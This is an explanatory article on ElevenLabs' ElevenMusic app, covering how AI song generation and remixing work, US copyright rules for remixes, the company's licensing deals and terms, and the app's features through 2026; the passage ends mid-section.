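# ElevenMusic: Streaming and Remixing Other People's AI Songs

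## How AI songs are made and what a remix changes

ElevenMusic is an app and website where people stream AI-generated songs that other users have published, remix them with an AI model and publish the results. ElevenLabs, a company known mainly for synthetic voices, released it in April 2026. *Introducing ElevenMusic*, the company's launch post, called listening "the starting point". A user who likes a track can change its genre or tempo to make a new one.

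People remixed records long before AI music software existed, and US copyright law has rules on what remixers may do with someone else's record. Those rules assume that people wrote and performed the song. That assumption often fails on ElevenMusic, so it helps to know how a model produces a song before asking who owns it.

### Eleven Music, ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative

ElevenLabs uses nearly the same name for Eleven Music, the model that generates the audio, and ElevenMusic, the app. The company does not always keep the two distinct. For example, *Eleven Music*, its documentation for the model, also refers to an "Eleven Music interface". ElevenLabs first released the model in August 2025 and has since released Music v2 and Music v2.5. *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) announced in September that v2.5 was now the app's default.

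ElevenCreative is a separate platform where businesses and video makers generate speech, sound effects and video as well as music. White (2026), in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*, describes ElevenMusic as built around songs, and ElevenCreative around projects that combine music with voiceover and pictures.

| Name | What it is | Who uses it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven Music | The music-generating model (v1, v2, v2.5) | Anyone using the products below | Through those products |
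| ElevenMusic | Consumer app and website for streaming, remixing and publishing | Listeners, hobbyists, independent artists | Free, or Pro at $9.99 a month |
| ElevenCreative | Production platform for voice, sound effects, video and music | Creators, studios, businesses | Free, or credits from an ElevenLabs plan |

The two subscriptions are separate. ElevenMusic Pro does not include ElevenLabs credits, and those credits cannot be used in the app. ElevenLabs also sells software developers direct access to the model, according to its June 2026 *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*.

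Remixing other users' tracks is possible only in the app. ElevenCreative has a seemingly similar feature called Audio Reference. A paying customer uploads about 30 seconds of music, and the model generates a new piece that follows its mood, tempo and instrumentation. ElevenLabs warns that this is not a remixing tool, and that uploading jazz and asking for rap may not work reliably.

*UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) covered a deal between ElevenLabs and Universal Music Group in September. The platform in the headline is a new service for remixing songs by participating Universal artists, separate from ElevenMusic. In the announcement, ElevenLabs (2026) described it as still in development.

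### From a prompt to a finished recording

A text-to-music model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that its developers fit to example recordings, paired where possible with written descriptions. Once fitted, the function generates new audio from a new description. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains how the published systems do this.

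Digital sound is a list of tens of thousands of numbers per second, and a model that had to predict a whole song one number at a time would be far too slow. So developers first train an encoder, which shrinks a recording to a much shorter code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues calculate the reduction for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its encoder converts 32,000 numbers a second into 200 tokens a second, each an entry from a table of 2,048, so half a minute of music shrinks from 960,000 numbers to 6,000 tokens. This compression loses some detail, which is why developers keep working on better encoders.

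The part that "composes" is a separate network, and it works on these codes and not on sound. MusicGen makes short instrumental clips. A full song is harder, because the singing has to follow the words, the band has to stay with the singer, and both have to hold together for several minutes. Several of the large song systems of 2026 deal with this by planning first:

1. The user types a prompt, say "slow country ballad, woman's voice", and supplies lyrics or lets the software write them. The system converts the words into numbers that steer the later steps.
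2. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes a plan of the song one token at a time. The plan carries the tune, the words and their timing, and leaves out most of what the voice and the instruments sound like.
3. A second model, the renderer, starts from random noise and corrects it in repeated passes until it has a detailed code that fits the plan, the prompt and the lyrics.
4. The decoder turns that code into audio, with voice and instruments together.

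*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) describes one such system. Its plan for a song consists of eight parallel streams of tokens. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) writes the first stream, and a much smaller one writes the rest. The renderer, which also has 8 billion parameters, then works on the whole song at once. A renderer normally trains on error-free plans taken from real recordings, but in use it receives plans written by a language model, and these contain many mistakes. The designers therefore damaged the plans during training but left the target recordings intact, so that the renderer learned to produce a good recording from a faulty plan.

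Other systems skip the plan and generate the whole song at once. ElevenLabs documents what Eleven Music can do (songs of up to five minutes, vocals in several languages, regeneration of a single section) but not how it is built. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that early commercial song generators also disclosed little about their design, and they list Suno and Udio, two of the best known, as undisclosed. The four steps are a fair description of the technology in general, but at most a guess about how Eleven Music works.

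Whatever the design, nobody sings or plays an instrument. The user gets a tune, lyrics and a finished performance in a single operation. In a recording studio, these come from different people, often years apart, and copyright law treats them separately.

### The song and the record

A pop record usually contains two works. The composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics, which US law calls a musical work. The sound recording is one recorded version of that composition. The two fall under different rules and commonly have different owners, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's leaflet for musicians, *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020).

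*The Music Royalty System Today*, a chapter of a University of Oregon textbook, uses the Eagles' "Take It Easy" as its example. Jackson Browne and Glenn Frey, who wrote the song, share half of the copyright in the composition, and their publisher, Warner/Chappell Music, owns the other half. The band's record company, Asylum Records, owns the copyright in the Eagles' 1972 recording. Each time someone buys or streams that recording, one royalty goes to the owners of the composition and another to the owner of the recording. When Browne released his own version in 1973, he created a second recording with its own copyright, but the composition and its owners stayed the same.

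This division is typical. Songwriters commonly sign their rights over to publishers, and labels usually control the licensing of recordings, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*. The performer may own neither the song nor the recording. When Eric Clapton recorded a Bob Marley song, Marley owned the song and RSO Records owned the recording, according to *Sound Recordings*, another chapter of the Oregon textbook. Clapton had a contract under which the label owed him royalties.

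### What a remixer normally needs

To make an ordinary remix, a producer takes an existing recording, ideally as stems (the separate tracks for voice, drums, bass and so on), keeps some of it, and replaces or rearranges the rest. A dance remix of "Take It Easy" might keep Frey's vocal, speed it up and put a drum machine underneath.

Such a track is a derivative work. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024) defines this as any work "based upon one or more preexisting works", including a musical arrangement and any form in which an earlier work is "recast, transformed, or adapted". Only the copyright owner may make derivative works or allow others to. The dance remix derives from both Browne and Frey's tune and Asylum's recording, so the producer needs permission from the owners of each. Music licensing professionals call this having to "clear both sides", according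 to the art
 guide from Audiomack, a streaming service. Releasing a remix in reliance on an exception, chiefly fair use, is risky.

A cover version is much easier. Under a compulsory licence, anyone may reproduce and distribute a composition in audio form on terms the law sets, and the songwriter normally cannot refuse. But the U.S. Copyright Office points out that this licence does not cover existing recordings of the song. A band can therefore record its own version of "Take It Easy" without Asylum's permission, but a remixer needs that permission to use the Eagles' own voices.

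The committee note printed in Justia's *1994 U.S. Code* (1994) explains that Congress did not want record companies to have rights against imitations. It therefore limited the recording owner's control over derivative works to those that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the "actual sounds fixed in the sound recording". Even a perfect soundalike falls outside that control. The composition owner's rights are not limited in this way, and a soundalike still uses the tune.

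Under section 103 of the copyright statute, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, copyright in a derivative work such as a remix covers only what its author added. Even with permission, the producer of the dance remix could own the new drum part but would gain no new claim to the tune. If the producer never asked for permission, copyright does not protect any part of the remix that uses the old material unlawfully.

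### Owning, having a licence, having a promise

Most of the confusion about AI music services comes from people saying they have "the rights" to a track when they may mean any of three different things.

An owner of a copyright can stop strangers from copying the work, and can sell the copyright or rent it out. The Oregon textbook compares the owner to a landlord. Someone with a licence is then the tenant, with permission to use the work on stated conditions. Most licences are nonexclusive, so the owner can give the same permission to a thousand other people, and the licensee cannot complain about any of them. (An exclusive licence is a stranger animal. The statute counts it as a transfer of ownership, even when it lasts only a few years.)

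A contractual right is a claim only on whoever made the promise. Clapton, for example, could demand his royalties only from his label. Many of the rights that AI music companies offer are also contractual. Mulliner told ElevenMusic users that they "have rights" to what they make on every plan, and added that those rights, and commercial use, vary with the subscription. Rights that vary this way come from the user's agreement with ElevenLabs. If a stranger copies the user's track from another website, that agreement is not much help, because the stranger never signed it, and the user would need a copyright instead.

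ElevenLabs cannot fix this by writing more generous terms. It can transfer whatever copyright it has in a track and promise never to make a claim of its own, but it cannot create a copyright where the law recognises none. US law recognises copyright only in what a human authored.

### When a model makes the track

Software can make a remix in ways that the people who wrote the old rules did not foresee. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe several ways to change one part of a song while keeping another, such as changing the instrument but keeping the melody. One works backwards from a recording to the noise from which the model would have generated it, then generates again with a new description. Another extracts the melody and builds new vocals and a new accompaniment around it. A third blanks out and regenerates one passage, leaving the rest of the audio in place.

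The last of these still uses the recording much as a conventional remix does. The melody method may leave none of the original sound in the result, which then looks more like a cover than a remix. On a plain reading of the statute, the songwriter's control over derivative works would reach that result, but the record company's would not. The record company may still have a claim, because somebody had to copy the recording into the system before the software could extract anything from it, and the right to control copying is separate.

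All of this assumes that the source track had a songwriter and a record company. If a model remixes an Eagles recording, the remixer still has to clear the rights with both. It is unclear whether the remixer would own any of the new version, since a person may have made very little of it. If a model generated the source track from one line of text, there may be no copyright in its melody or its recording. In that case there are no rights to clear, and only the platform's contract limits who may remix the track or earn from it. A producer who reworked such a track by hand could own more of the remix than anyone owns of the original.

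On ElevenMusic, a model can make both the original song and the remix. One person generates a song from a prompt, and another presses a button to get a reggae version. This raises the questions of which of them, if either, owns any of the music and what the second person needed from the first.

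## August 2025 to March 2026: a licensed music model and a marketplace for businesses

Before ElevenLabs had an app for listeners, it sold generated music mainly to people who wanted to use it in something else, such as an advert or a game. It released Eleven Music on its website on 5 August 2025. The launch announcement listed "everyday users" among the intended customers, but chief executive Mati Staniszewski said the company built the product because of "massive demand" from its enterprise partners and users.

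Kobalt, a large independent music publisher, told its songwriters in an email obtained by Billboard that the model was meant to power a "scalable, AI-driven production music library" for studios, brands and creators. Composers write production music to be licensed as background, often without knowing what it will accompany. Kobalt also listed novelty songs and music that people could safely post on social platforms as possible uses. It assured its writers that the model would add to the traditional uses of their songs and not replace them. This is harder to believe for production music than for pop hits, because a customer who generates a backing track has no need to license one.

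### The deals with SourceAudio, Kobalt and Merlin

SourceAudio runs a platform where makers of films, television and adverts find and license music. In July 2025 SourceAudio (2025) announced that it would be ElevenLabs' preferred licensing partner and give the company access to millions of songs for training. Owners had already opted 14 million songs into SourceAudio's programme for AI developers, though SourceAudio did not say in the announcement how many of them ElevenLabs would use. The platform's catalogues come from independent labels and production-music libraries, so ElevenLabs could train on the kind of music it meant to sell.

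The deals with Kobalt and Merlin got more attention. Merlin negotiates with digital services over sound recordings on behalf of independent labels and distributors, while Kobalt deals in compositions. Neither deal covered a whole catalogue. According to Billboard, each artist or songwriter had to opt in, and at first only those whose recordings and compositions Merlin's members and Kobalt controlled completely could do so. This excluded, for example, a song that a Kobalt songwriter had written for a singer on a Universal label.

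Kobalt's deal was worldwide and ran for two years. Writers who opted in would share a royalty pool. Kobalt told them that outputs would contain no existing lyrics, titles, artists' names or "identifiable soundalikes", and that watermarks would help track how people used the music.

These two deals covered Eleven Music Pro, a successor planned for the following months, not the model that ElevenLabs released that day. The company had built the first model with "a range of partners", most of whom it did not name. Some coverage missed the distinction between the two models. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing* (2025), for example, credited Merlin and Kobalt with helping to develop the launch model.

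None of the three major record companies took part. Asked about them on launch day, Staniszewski said he would love to work with Universal, Warner and Sony. The Universal deal came 13 months later.

### What "licensed" covers

At the time, major labels were suing the rival song generators Suno and Udio over the recordings in their training data. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* contrasted Eleven Music with these rivals, and ElevenLabs has advertised its music model as licensed ever since.

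"Licensed" means that the rights holders agreed to let ElevenLabs train a model on their songs. This protects ElevenLabs from a lawsuit by those rights holders over the training, and gives customers some assurance that a court will not order the product off the market. But it does not make customers the owners of what the model generates.

The ownership clause is in a separate document, the European terms of service that ElevenLabs (2025) issued the day before the launch. It says customers keep all rights in their output "as between you and ElevenLabs". This amounts to a promise by ElevenLabs not to claim the song, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

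ElevenLabs was also more cautious in its contracts than in its publicity. In the launch announcement, it described outputs as "cleared for broad commercial use". In its *Music Terms* (2025), it gave no warranty of title or non-infringement, and warned that other customers might receive similar or identical music. According to ElevenLabs' help page *Can I publish the content I generate on the platform?*, customers on paid plans may use what they generate commercially only if they hold the necessary intellectual property rights in it, but the company does not tell them whether they do.

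### The first terms and the November revision

The launch terms suited people who wanted background music. Customers could not sell, license or distribute a track "on a standalone basis", or build a music library for any commercial purpose. They could not include the name of an artist, song or label in a prompt. ElevenLabs also excluded whole sectors, including weapons, tobacco, religious organisations and political campaigns.

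Other limits depended on the subscription. Customers on the free plan could generate 11 minutes of music a month, but could not download it or use it commercially. According to Billboard, customers on the Free, Starter and Enterprise plans could not release their music on Spotify and similar services, though those on the Creator plan could. A business such as an advertising agency has little reason to release its background music as a single, and Enterprise customers could put the music in television programmes and films, which the smaller plans did not allow.

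ElevenLabs kept revising these rules. The 14 August version no longer listed streaming release among the uses forbidden to Starter customers, and prohibited only libraries of more than 100 tracks (ElevenLabs, 2025). A larger revision, the *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (ElevenLabs, 2025), applied to customers who enrolled from 21 November. It replaced the short list of forbidden uses with a table of rights for each plan.

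| | August 2025 (version of the 14th) | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use on the free plan | No | No | Yes, except film, TV, radio and larger games |
| Release on streaming services | Starter to Business | Creator to Business; Enterprise by agreement | Creator and above |
| Online adverts | All paid plans | Scale and Business; Enterprise by agreement | All plans |
| Music libraries for other people to use | None above 100 tracks | None; Enterprise by agreement | None without written permission |

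The November revision mostly made the terms stricter. Creator customers who signed up in September could use a generated track in a podcast or an online advert, but those who signed up in December could do neither. Both groups could still release tracks on Spotify. Every plan below Enterprise now also required a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", as prominent as the text around it.

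Under the same terms, customers who upgraded to a more expensive plan gained that plan's rights over everything already in their accounts, while those who downgraded kept their earlier rights to the songs they already had. Two people could therefore have identical audio files but different rights to use them.

ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), the current version, reversed much of this. Even free customers may now use their music commercially in most settings, though they still cannot download it or release it on streaming services. They are also the only customers who have to credit the company. These terms cover ElevenLabs' music service for creators and businesses, while ElevenMusic, the consumer app, has separate terms.

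### The Eleven Album

In January 2026 ElevenLabs released *The Eleven Album*, the first of what became two volumes, with tracks by 13 acts including Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the Brazilian producer KondZilla. The album advertised the model, and the company's marketing emphasized ownership. The artists kept full ownership of their tracks and all the streaming revenue, according to ElevenLabs (2026). Minnelli said the company "makes it possible for anyone to be a creator and owner".

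The artists' contributions varied from track to track. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album*, citing Billboard, reported that some songs were entirely AI-generated, at times with synthetic soundalikes of famous singers who had consented. On others, songwriters added their own ideas and voices to a generated backing track. Emily Falvey, a Nashville songwriter, wrote a song over a tropical house track from the model. Falvey has a good claim to own what she wrote, but for a song that the model generated whole, "full ownership" may mean little more than that ElevenLabs does not claim it.

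### How the Music Marketplace works

By March 2026, ElevenLabs customers had generated nearly 14 million songs, about as many as SourceAudio offered for AI training. ElevenLabs then gave customers a place to sell their songs, the Music Marketplace inside ElevenCreative. It launched a month before the consumer app and was the company's first scheme for reusing other users' songs.

The company modeled the marketplace on its voice library, where people offer synthetic copies of their voices and earn money when subscribers use them. It had paid those people more than $11 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace*, and Staniszewski thought musicians could earn just as much. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* objected to the comparison because people have rights in their own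 voices, whereas a fully AI-generated song has no copyright protection.

The Marketplace can work without copyright because buyers and sellers have both signed a contract with ElevenLabs. A seller can publish up to five songs made with Eleven Music a day, according to ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?*. ElevenLabs sets the price. Under ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), the song remains the seller's output and the buyer gets a non-exclusive licence, although the button is labelled "purchase".

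The buyer chooses one of three licences, each of which includes everything in the one before:

- **Social Media** covers the buyer's own channels, including podcasts and videos that earn advertising money.
- **Paid Marketing** adds adverts, work for clients and commercial products.
- **Offline** adds live events, trade shows and music played in shops.

Using a song in television, film or radio requires a separate agreement with ElevenLabs. No licence allows the buyer to release the song on a music streaming service, resell it or claim to own it.

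With any of the three, the buyer can also remix the song as often as they like while they have a paid subscription. According to ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* documentation, each remix carries the same licence and restrictions as the source track, so even extensive changes give the buyer no additional rights.

Sellers receive a share of the price, starting at 25%. In return, the Addendum requires them to waive any royalties from ElevenLabs and from buyers, now and in future. They can withdraw a song from sale by deleting it, but existing buyers keep their licences and do not have to delete anything.

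### One purchase and one remix

Suppose Ana generates a quiet guitar piece and publishes it. Ben, who films cooking videos, buys a Social Media licence for it, and Ana receives a share of what he pays. Ben then remixes the piece as a bossa nova and uses the remix in every episode. He doesn't need a second licence for the remix, and Ana earns nothing more from it.

A saucepan company then hires Ben to make an advert and asks for the same tune. Ben cannot use the bossa nova, because it still has the Social Media licence of Ana's original and an advert needs a Paid Marketing licence. He has to license Ana's piece again at the higher level. Ana gets a share of that second purchase but no royalty from the advert's broadcasts or views, even if it is very successful.

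Viewers like the tune, and Ben wants to put it on Spotify. No Marketplace licence permits that. Ana may be able to release the original there, since sellers keep their rights and a Creator subscription allows release on streaming services. Ben could argue that the bossa nova is his own output and so belongs to him under the general terms. But the Marketplace rules forbid buyers to claim ownership of the music, and ElevenLabs' supplementary terms override the general ones where they conflict.

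Ben keeps his licence if Ana later deletes the piece. According to the documentation, he also keeps it if he stops subscribing, although he can no longer download the piece or make new remixes. The Addendum, however, grants the licence only for as long as ElevenLabs permits the buyer to use the Marketplace. If the company banned Ben for an unrelated offence, he could lose the right to use music that is already in a hundred finished videos.

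### From clients to fans

When ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic on 29 April 2026, Billboard described a "significant shift" in its business plan, with the company now "chasing the everyday music fan" instead of professionals looking for production music. The change was large, because the Marketplace rules are written for buyers who need music for a video, an advert or a shop, whereas a fan may simply want to listen. The rules also forbid buyers from releasing the songs, which is what a musician would most want to do with them.

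ElevenLabs kept its business customers while it pursued fans. The October 2026 version of its terms of service still listed the Marketplace Addendum among the rules in force (ElevenLabs, 2026). How people could reuse a song now depended partly on which ElevenLabs product they found it in.

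## From April 2026: how streaming and remixing work in the app

ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic twice in one month. It first released an iPhone app on 1 April 2026, after listing it in the App Store with a release date for several weeks. In that early listing, ElevenLabs promised personal recommendations, an "indie-first catalog" and simple tools for making songs, but did not mention remixing.

On the first day, users could already find songs that other people had made and remix them by typing a prompt, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile*. The app otherwise looked much like an ordinary streaming service, with charts, new releases and stations for moods such as Focus and Late Night.

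The second launch, on 29 April, brought a separate website, an album that ElevenLabs had commissioned for remixing, and a scheme for paying artists. Billboard described remixing as available from that day, though iPhone users had been doing it for four weeks. ElevenLabs now centred its publicity on remixing, promising that it would make listeners "active participants". A day later, the music distributor Believe said it had also signed a licensing agreement with ElevenLabs.

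### From the feed to a published remix

Suppose Carla opens the website and plays a slow piano ballad published by another user, Dan. Wieduwilt explains in the step-by-step guide *How to Use ElevenMusic* that she can browse the feed, which ElevenLabs calls Explore, without an account, but needs a free one to generate anything. Each track in the feed has a one-click Remix button, according to *ElevenMusic*, a review by The AI Musicpreneur on the same website as the guide.

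Carla presses the button and types "reggae, a bit faster". ElevenLabs' short product description, *ElevenMusic*, lists genre, tempo and arrangement as things a remixer can change. Because the instruction is ordinary text, she can also ask for a happier mood, though the model may not follow the request exactly.

The app then generates a new track. A song from scratch takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to Wieduwilt, and a remix probably takes about as long. Free users get one version at a time, while Pro subscribers can get up to four. If Carla dislikes the result, she can reword the prompt and try again.

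If Carla likes the reggae version, she can publish it alongside Dan's ballad, because ElevenLabs invites people to publish remixes as well as original songs. The first time she publishes, the app asks for an artist name and creates a public artist page, where her later tracks will also appear. A third user can then press Remix on Carla's version and ask for techno, and after a few rounds of this there may be little of Dan's song left. ElevenLabs has not explained whether the model would make the techno version only from the reggae version or also from the ballad.

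Users who start a new song in the app's Studio have more settings. Wieduwilt lists a length between 15 seconds and five minutes, a switch for removing vocals, and a separate box for the user's own lyrics. Keywords such as "soul, mellow, female vocals" gave the model clearer direction than a full sentence.

Users who don't want to write lyrics can choose a "writing engine" to do it. One option, Deep, uses a model from xAI and is meant to write more nuanced lyrics. Another, Fast, uses a model from OpenAI. A song's lyrics may therefore come from a different company's model than its vocals.

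### Generating a new track from an old one

A conventional remixer would work from the stems of Dan's ballad. If Dan no longer had them, software could split the finished recording into approximate stems, and ElevenMusic's Pro plan includes a tool for this. Whatever the remixer kept would still be Dan's recording, which limits how far the song can change. Vocals phrased for a slow ballad will still sound like a ballad over a reggae beat.

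A generative model can instead generate a new version of the song. Engineers call this conditioning the model on a reference track, which means giving it the track as an input alongside the text prompt. The system usually reduces the track to a short description, such as an outline of the melody or a summary of the overall sound, and the model generates an entire song from that description and the prompt. The new file contains none of the original recording, even where the two sound alike.

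Which parts of the original song a remix keeps depends on what the system passes to the generator. ByteDance's *Audio Prompting*, a demonstration of its Seed-Music system, has two modes. Continuation keeps features such as the reference song's melody and rhythm, and the result could pass for another section of the same track. Style Transfer creates a new melody and chords, but the new song would still fit in the same playlist as the reference.

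Carla wants the same tune in a different style, which neither mode quite offers. Researchers call this cover song generation. It is nearly the opposite of style transfer, and it is hard to do accurately. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (Xu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that preserves reference melodies more accurately than leading proprietary systems, so some of the best commercial products still lose more of the tune than they need to.

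Developers also have to keep the generator from relying too much on the reference track, because if it receives every detail, it may simply reproduce the track. *Audio Conditioning for Music Generation via Discrete Bottleneck Features* (2024) passes the reference through a bottleneck that carries only part of the information. The researchers also tried learning an artificial "word" from a single song, which a user could then put in a prompt, but for some songs this produced only glitches.

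Some products let the user set how closely the output follows the reference. Udio, for example, has a "Style Strength" slider from 0 to 100%. A standard way to build such a control is classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes two predictions, A without the reference and B with it, and the software combines them as A + w × (B − A). The reference has no effect when w is 0, the result is B when w is 1, and higher values exaggerate the reference's effect.

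### What ElevenLabs has not explained about Remix

ElevenLabs has not explained which of these methods its Remix button uses, or whether the model receives the source track's audio. If Dan generated his ballad in the app, the software could take his lyrics and prompt, replace "piano ballad" with "reggae", and generate the song again. This would be inexpensive, but the new version would probably have a different tune.

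The company has said more about a related feature. Since July, users have been able to upload a track to ElevenMusic and have the model match its style, instrumentation and feel, as Mulliner describes in *Introducing References*. Uploads can last from ten seconds to five minutes. ElevenCreative has the same capability under the name Audio Reference, which ElevenLabs does not intend for changing a song's genre, as it explains in its help page *Can Audio Reference remix a song or change its genre?*

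The first use ElevenLabs advertises for Remix is changing a song's genre. So either Remix works in some other way, or it changes genres less reliably than the advertising suggests.

There is weak evidence that Remix uses audio references. When ElevenLabs changed its download rules in September, Mulliner wrote that users could not download tracks that "reference other artists' songs". Most of these tracks are probably remixes, because the app rejects uploads that match recordings owned by someone else. But "reference" may loosely mean any kind of borrowing.

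The upload check, as Mulliner describes it, looks for matching recordings. It might not catch a famous song that a user sings at home and uploads, because the recording is the user's own and only the composition belongs to someone else.

These details affect whether Carla has adapted Dan's composition. If her reggae version keeps his tune and words, it is an adaptation. If the model took only the mood of his recording and wrote a new tune and new words, it is hard to see what part of the composition she has used. The app would call either version a remix.

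### Who made the source tracks

ElevenLabs said at the April relaunch that "over 4,000 independent and emerging artists" were already creating on the platform. Billboard called them "human artists", while The AI Musicpreneur counted more than 4,000 tracks, not artists. Billboard's description is compatible with ElevenLabs's, but it reveals little about how people made the music. Anyone who publishes a track on ElevenMusic gets an artist page, so by this definition a "human artist" can be someone who typed "dreamy hip-hop" and pressed two buttons.

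ElevenLabs has not said how many of the 4,000 sing or play an instrument. The company states in its help page *What is ElevenMusic?* that "every track on the platform is built on our Music model". That would make the whole catalogue AI music, though it doesn't show how much people added to the tracks.

*Eleven Album Vol. 2* came out with the relaunch. Its eight tracks feature acts including Danger Twins, Justin Love and Kes, and the album highlights songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. The executive producer, Roahn Hylton, whose credits include Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande, said that "real singers performed the vocals", according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*.

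Hylton and the help page can both be right if people wrote and sang the songs with some help from the model. Billboard described both Eleven Albums as AI-assisted. On the first, some songwriters sang their own material over generated backing tracks. ElevenLabs did not say in its launch post what the model contributed to each track on the second.

By November, users could also upload a track they had already produced and edit it in the app, according to White. If someone uploads a home recording and changes only the bridge, almost everything in the finished track is human work. The software directory ustack.app reports that ElevenMusic's site labels some tracks "Original recording".

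Carla could therefore press the same Remix button on a song that Danger Twins wrote and sang, a singer's own lyrics set to generated music, or a track generated entirely from six words of text. Songwriters and performers may have rights in what she uses from the Danger Twins song, while there may be nobody with rights in the track generated from six words.

### Prices and limits

Reports of ElevenMusic's limits differ, mostly because ElevenLabs lowered them soon after the first launch. Music Business Worldwide gave the limits for 1 April. By May, Holguin was reporting lower limits in *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic, a new AI music generation platform*, and ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* gives the same ones.

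| | 1 April 2026 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan | 7 songs a day | 5 songs a day |
| Pro plan | 500 songs a month | 400 songs a month |
| Pro storage | More than 500 GB | 100 GB |
| Pro price | $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year | $9.99 a month, or $7.99 a month on an annual plan |

The price did not really change, since $95.90 a year is about $7.99 a month, and White still gave the monthly price as $9.99 in November. The song limits probably also stayed the same, because the new download limits ElevenLabs set in September were the same numbers, five a day and 400 a month.

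At the April launch, remixes counted towards the daily limit. If Carla needed three attempts to get a reggae version she liked, that used three of her seven songs for the day. ElevenLabs' later help page mentions only "tracks" and has no separate allowance for remixes, so the same attempts would presumably now use three of her five. Listening does not count towards the limit.

A free user who generated five songs every day would have about 150 a month. Pro subscribers get less than three times as many, but they can make 50 in one evening. They also get the stem-separation tool, generated cover art, song statistics and the chance to earn royalties.

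### Sounds, Composer and Muse

The Remix button makes a whole new track from one instruction, so a musician who wants to change only the second chorus needs finer control. ElevenLabs spent much of 2026 adding it. Music v2, released on 26 May, let users select one section of a song and regenerate only that part. Four more features, including References, followed in June and July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic*. ElevenLabs then released Sounds, Composer and Muse within two weeks in August.

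Sounds, released on 13 August, is a library of short AI-generated recordings such as drum loops, bass lines and snatches of vocals. Anyone with a free account can download them, and users who can't find what they need can have the model generate it from a description, as Mulliner explains in *Sounds on ElevenMusic*. This is the closest of the three to traditional production, because a producer who downloads a drum loop decides where it goes, what plays over it and when it stops.

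ElevenLabs' *Composer* introduced a section-by-section editor on 25 August. The user can change the style, tempo, energy, instrumentation, key or length of one section without changing the rest of the song. A songwriter who finds a chorus too high could move it to a lower key, generate several takes, keep the best and repeat it at the end. Users also no longer have to regenerate the whole song to hear a rewritten line sung.

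Researchers have built similar control into *Muse* (2026), a model that can write a song segment by segment and is unrelated to the ElevenMusic feature of the same name. ElevenLabs has not said whether Composer works similarly.

Composer users can start with their own lyrics or track, a prompt or a blank page, but ElevenLabs does not list another user's song as an option. Dan can therefore rewrite one line of his ballad, but Carla may have to accept or reject each reggae version as a whole. Pro subscribers could still separate a track into stems, though ElevenLabs does not say whether this works on other people's songs.

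ElevenMusic released its own Muse on 27 August. White calls it "a conversational co-writer" that takes the user from an idea to a finished track. Using it is more like briefing a producer than editing a recording. A beginner may find it easier to ask for "something sadder" than to choose a key, but the result then depends on how the software interprets "sadder". The user can give very detailed instructions or leave nearly everything to Muse.

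By late November, users could also save finished tracks directly to SoundCloud. Remixes were still more limited than original songs, because the September download restriction applied to tracks based on other artists' work.

### Credit, and refusing a remix

If Carla's reggae version becomes popular, Dan may want listeners to know where it came from. ElevenLabs said at the relaunch that its licensed model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community". Attribution could mean crediting Dan on Carla's track or crediting the musicians whose recordings trained the model. ElevenLabs does not describe any credit or link from a remix to its source in its launch post, help pages or November product comparison.

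According to ustack.app, some items on the site are labeled "ELEVEN REMIX". Listeners can see from this label that a track is a remix, but not whose song was remixed. ElevenLabs probably has that information, because its software must somehow identify tracks based on other artists' songs to block their download.

Suno, ElevenMusic's largest rival, does credit the original song on each remix and link back to it, according to Suno's *Remix FAQ's*. Suno users can also switch off "Allow Remixes" for any of their songs at any time.

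ElevenLabs describes no setting in ElevenMusic that blocks remixes, and no step at which Dan would approve Carla's version before she published it. The company says explicitly that Sounds users have no choice, and that every loop they generate goes into the public library. Songs, however, go public only when their makers publish them. Unless ElevenMusic has a setting the company hasn't described, an artist can prevent remixes only by keeping the song unpublished, which also means having no listeners for it on the platform.

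## The claim that listeners become participants, and the evidence for it

ElevenLabs explained the Remix button in its launch post of 29 April by saying that remixing "turns passive listeners into active participants". It said artists would get "continuous feedback loops" and wider reach, and their audiences would become "collaborators".

In one sense the slogan cannot fail. If Carla turns Dan's ballad into reggae, she has done more than listen to it. The claim is only interesting if it holds for many people and does something for the artists, and in that form it makes at least four predictions that could turn out wrong:

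1. Many listeners want to change the songs they hear.
2. Given an easy tool, many of them will.
3. Remixing a song strengthens a fan's attachment to the artist.
4. The artist reaches more people as a result.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. People might enjoy remixing but forget whose song they started with, or a few keen remixers might bring an artist a large audience that never remixes anything.

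### The people who made the case

Kevin Jonas Sr., the founder and chairman of Jonas Group Entertainment, made the fullest argument at the launch. He said that fans "want to feel like they're part of the music" and that ElevenMusic turns a song into "something people can step into, not just listen to". He thought this kind of engagement would help artists who want a lasting audience. His company manages Danger Twins, one of the acts on the album that ElevenLabs released for remixing.

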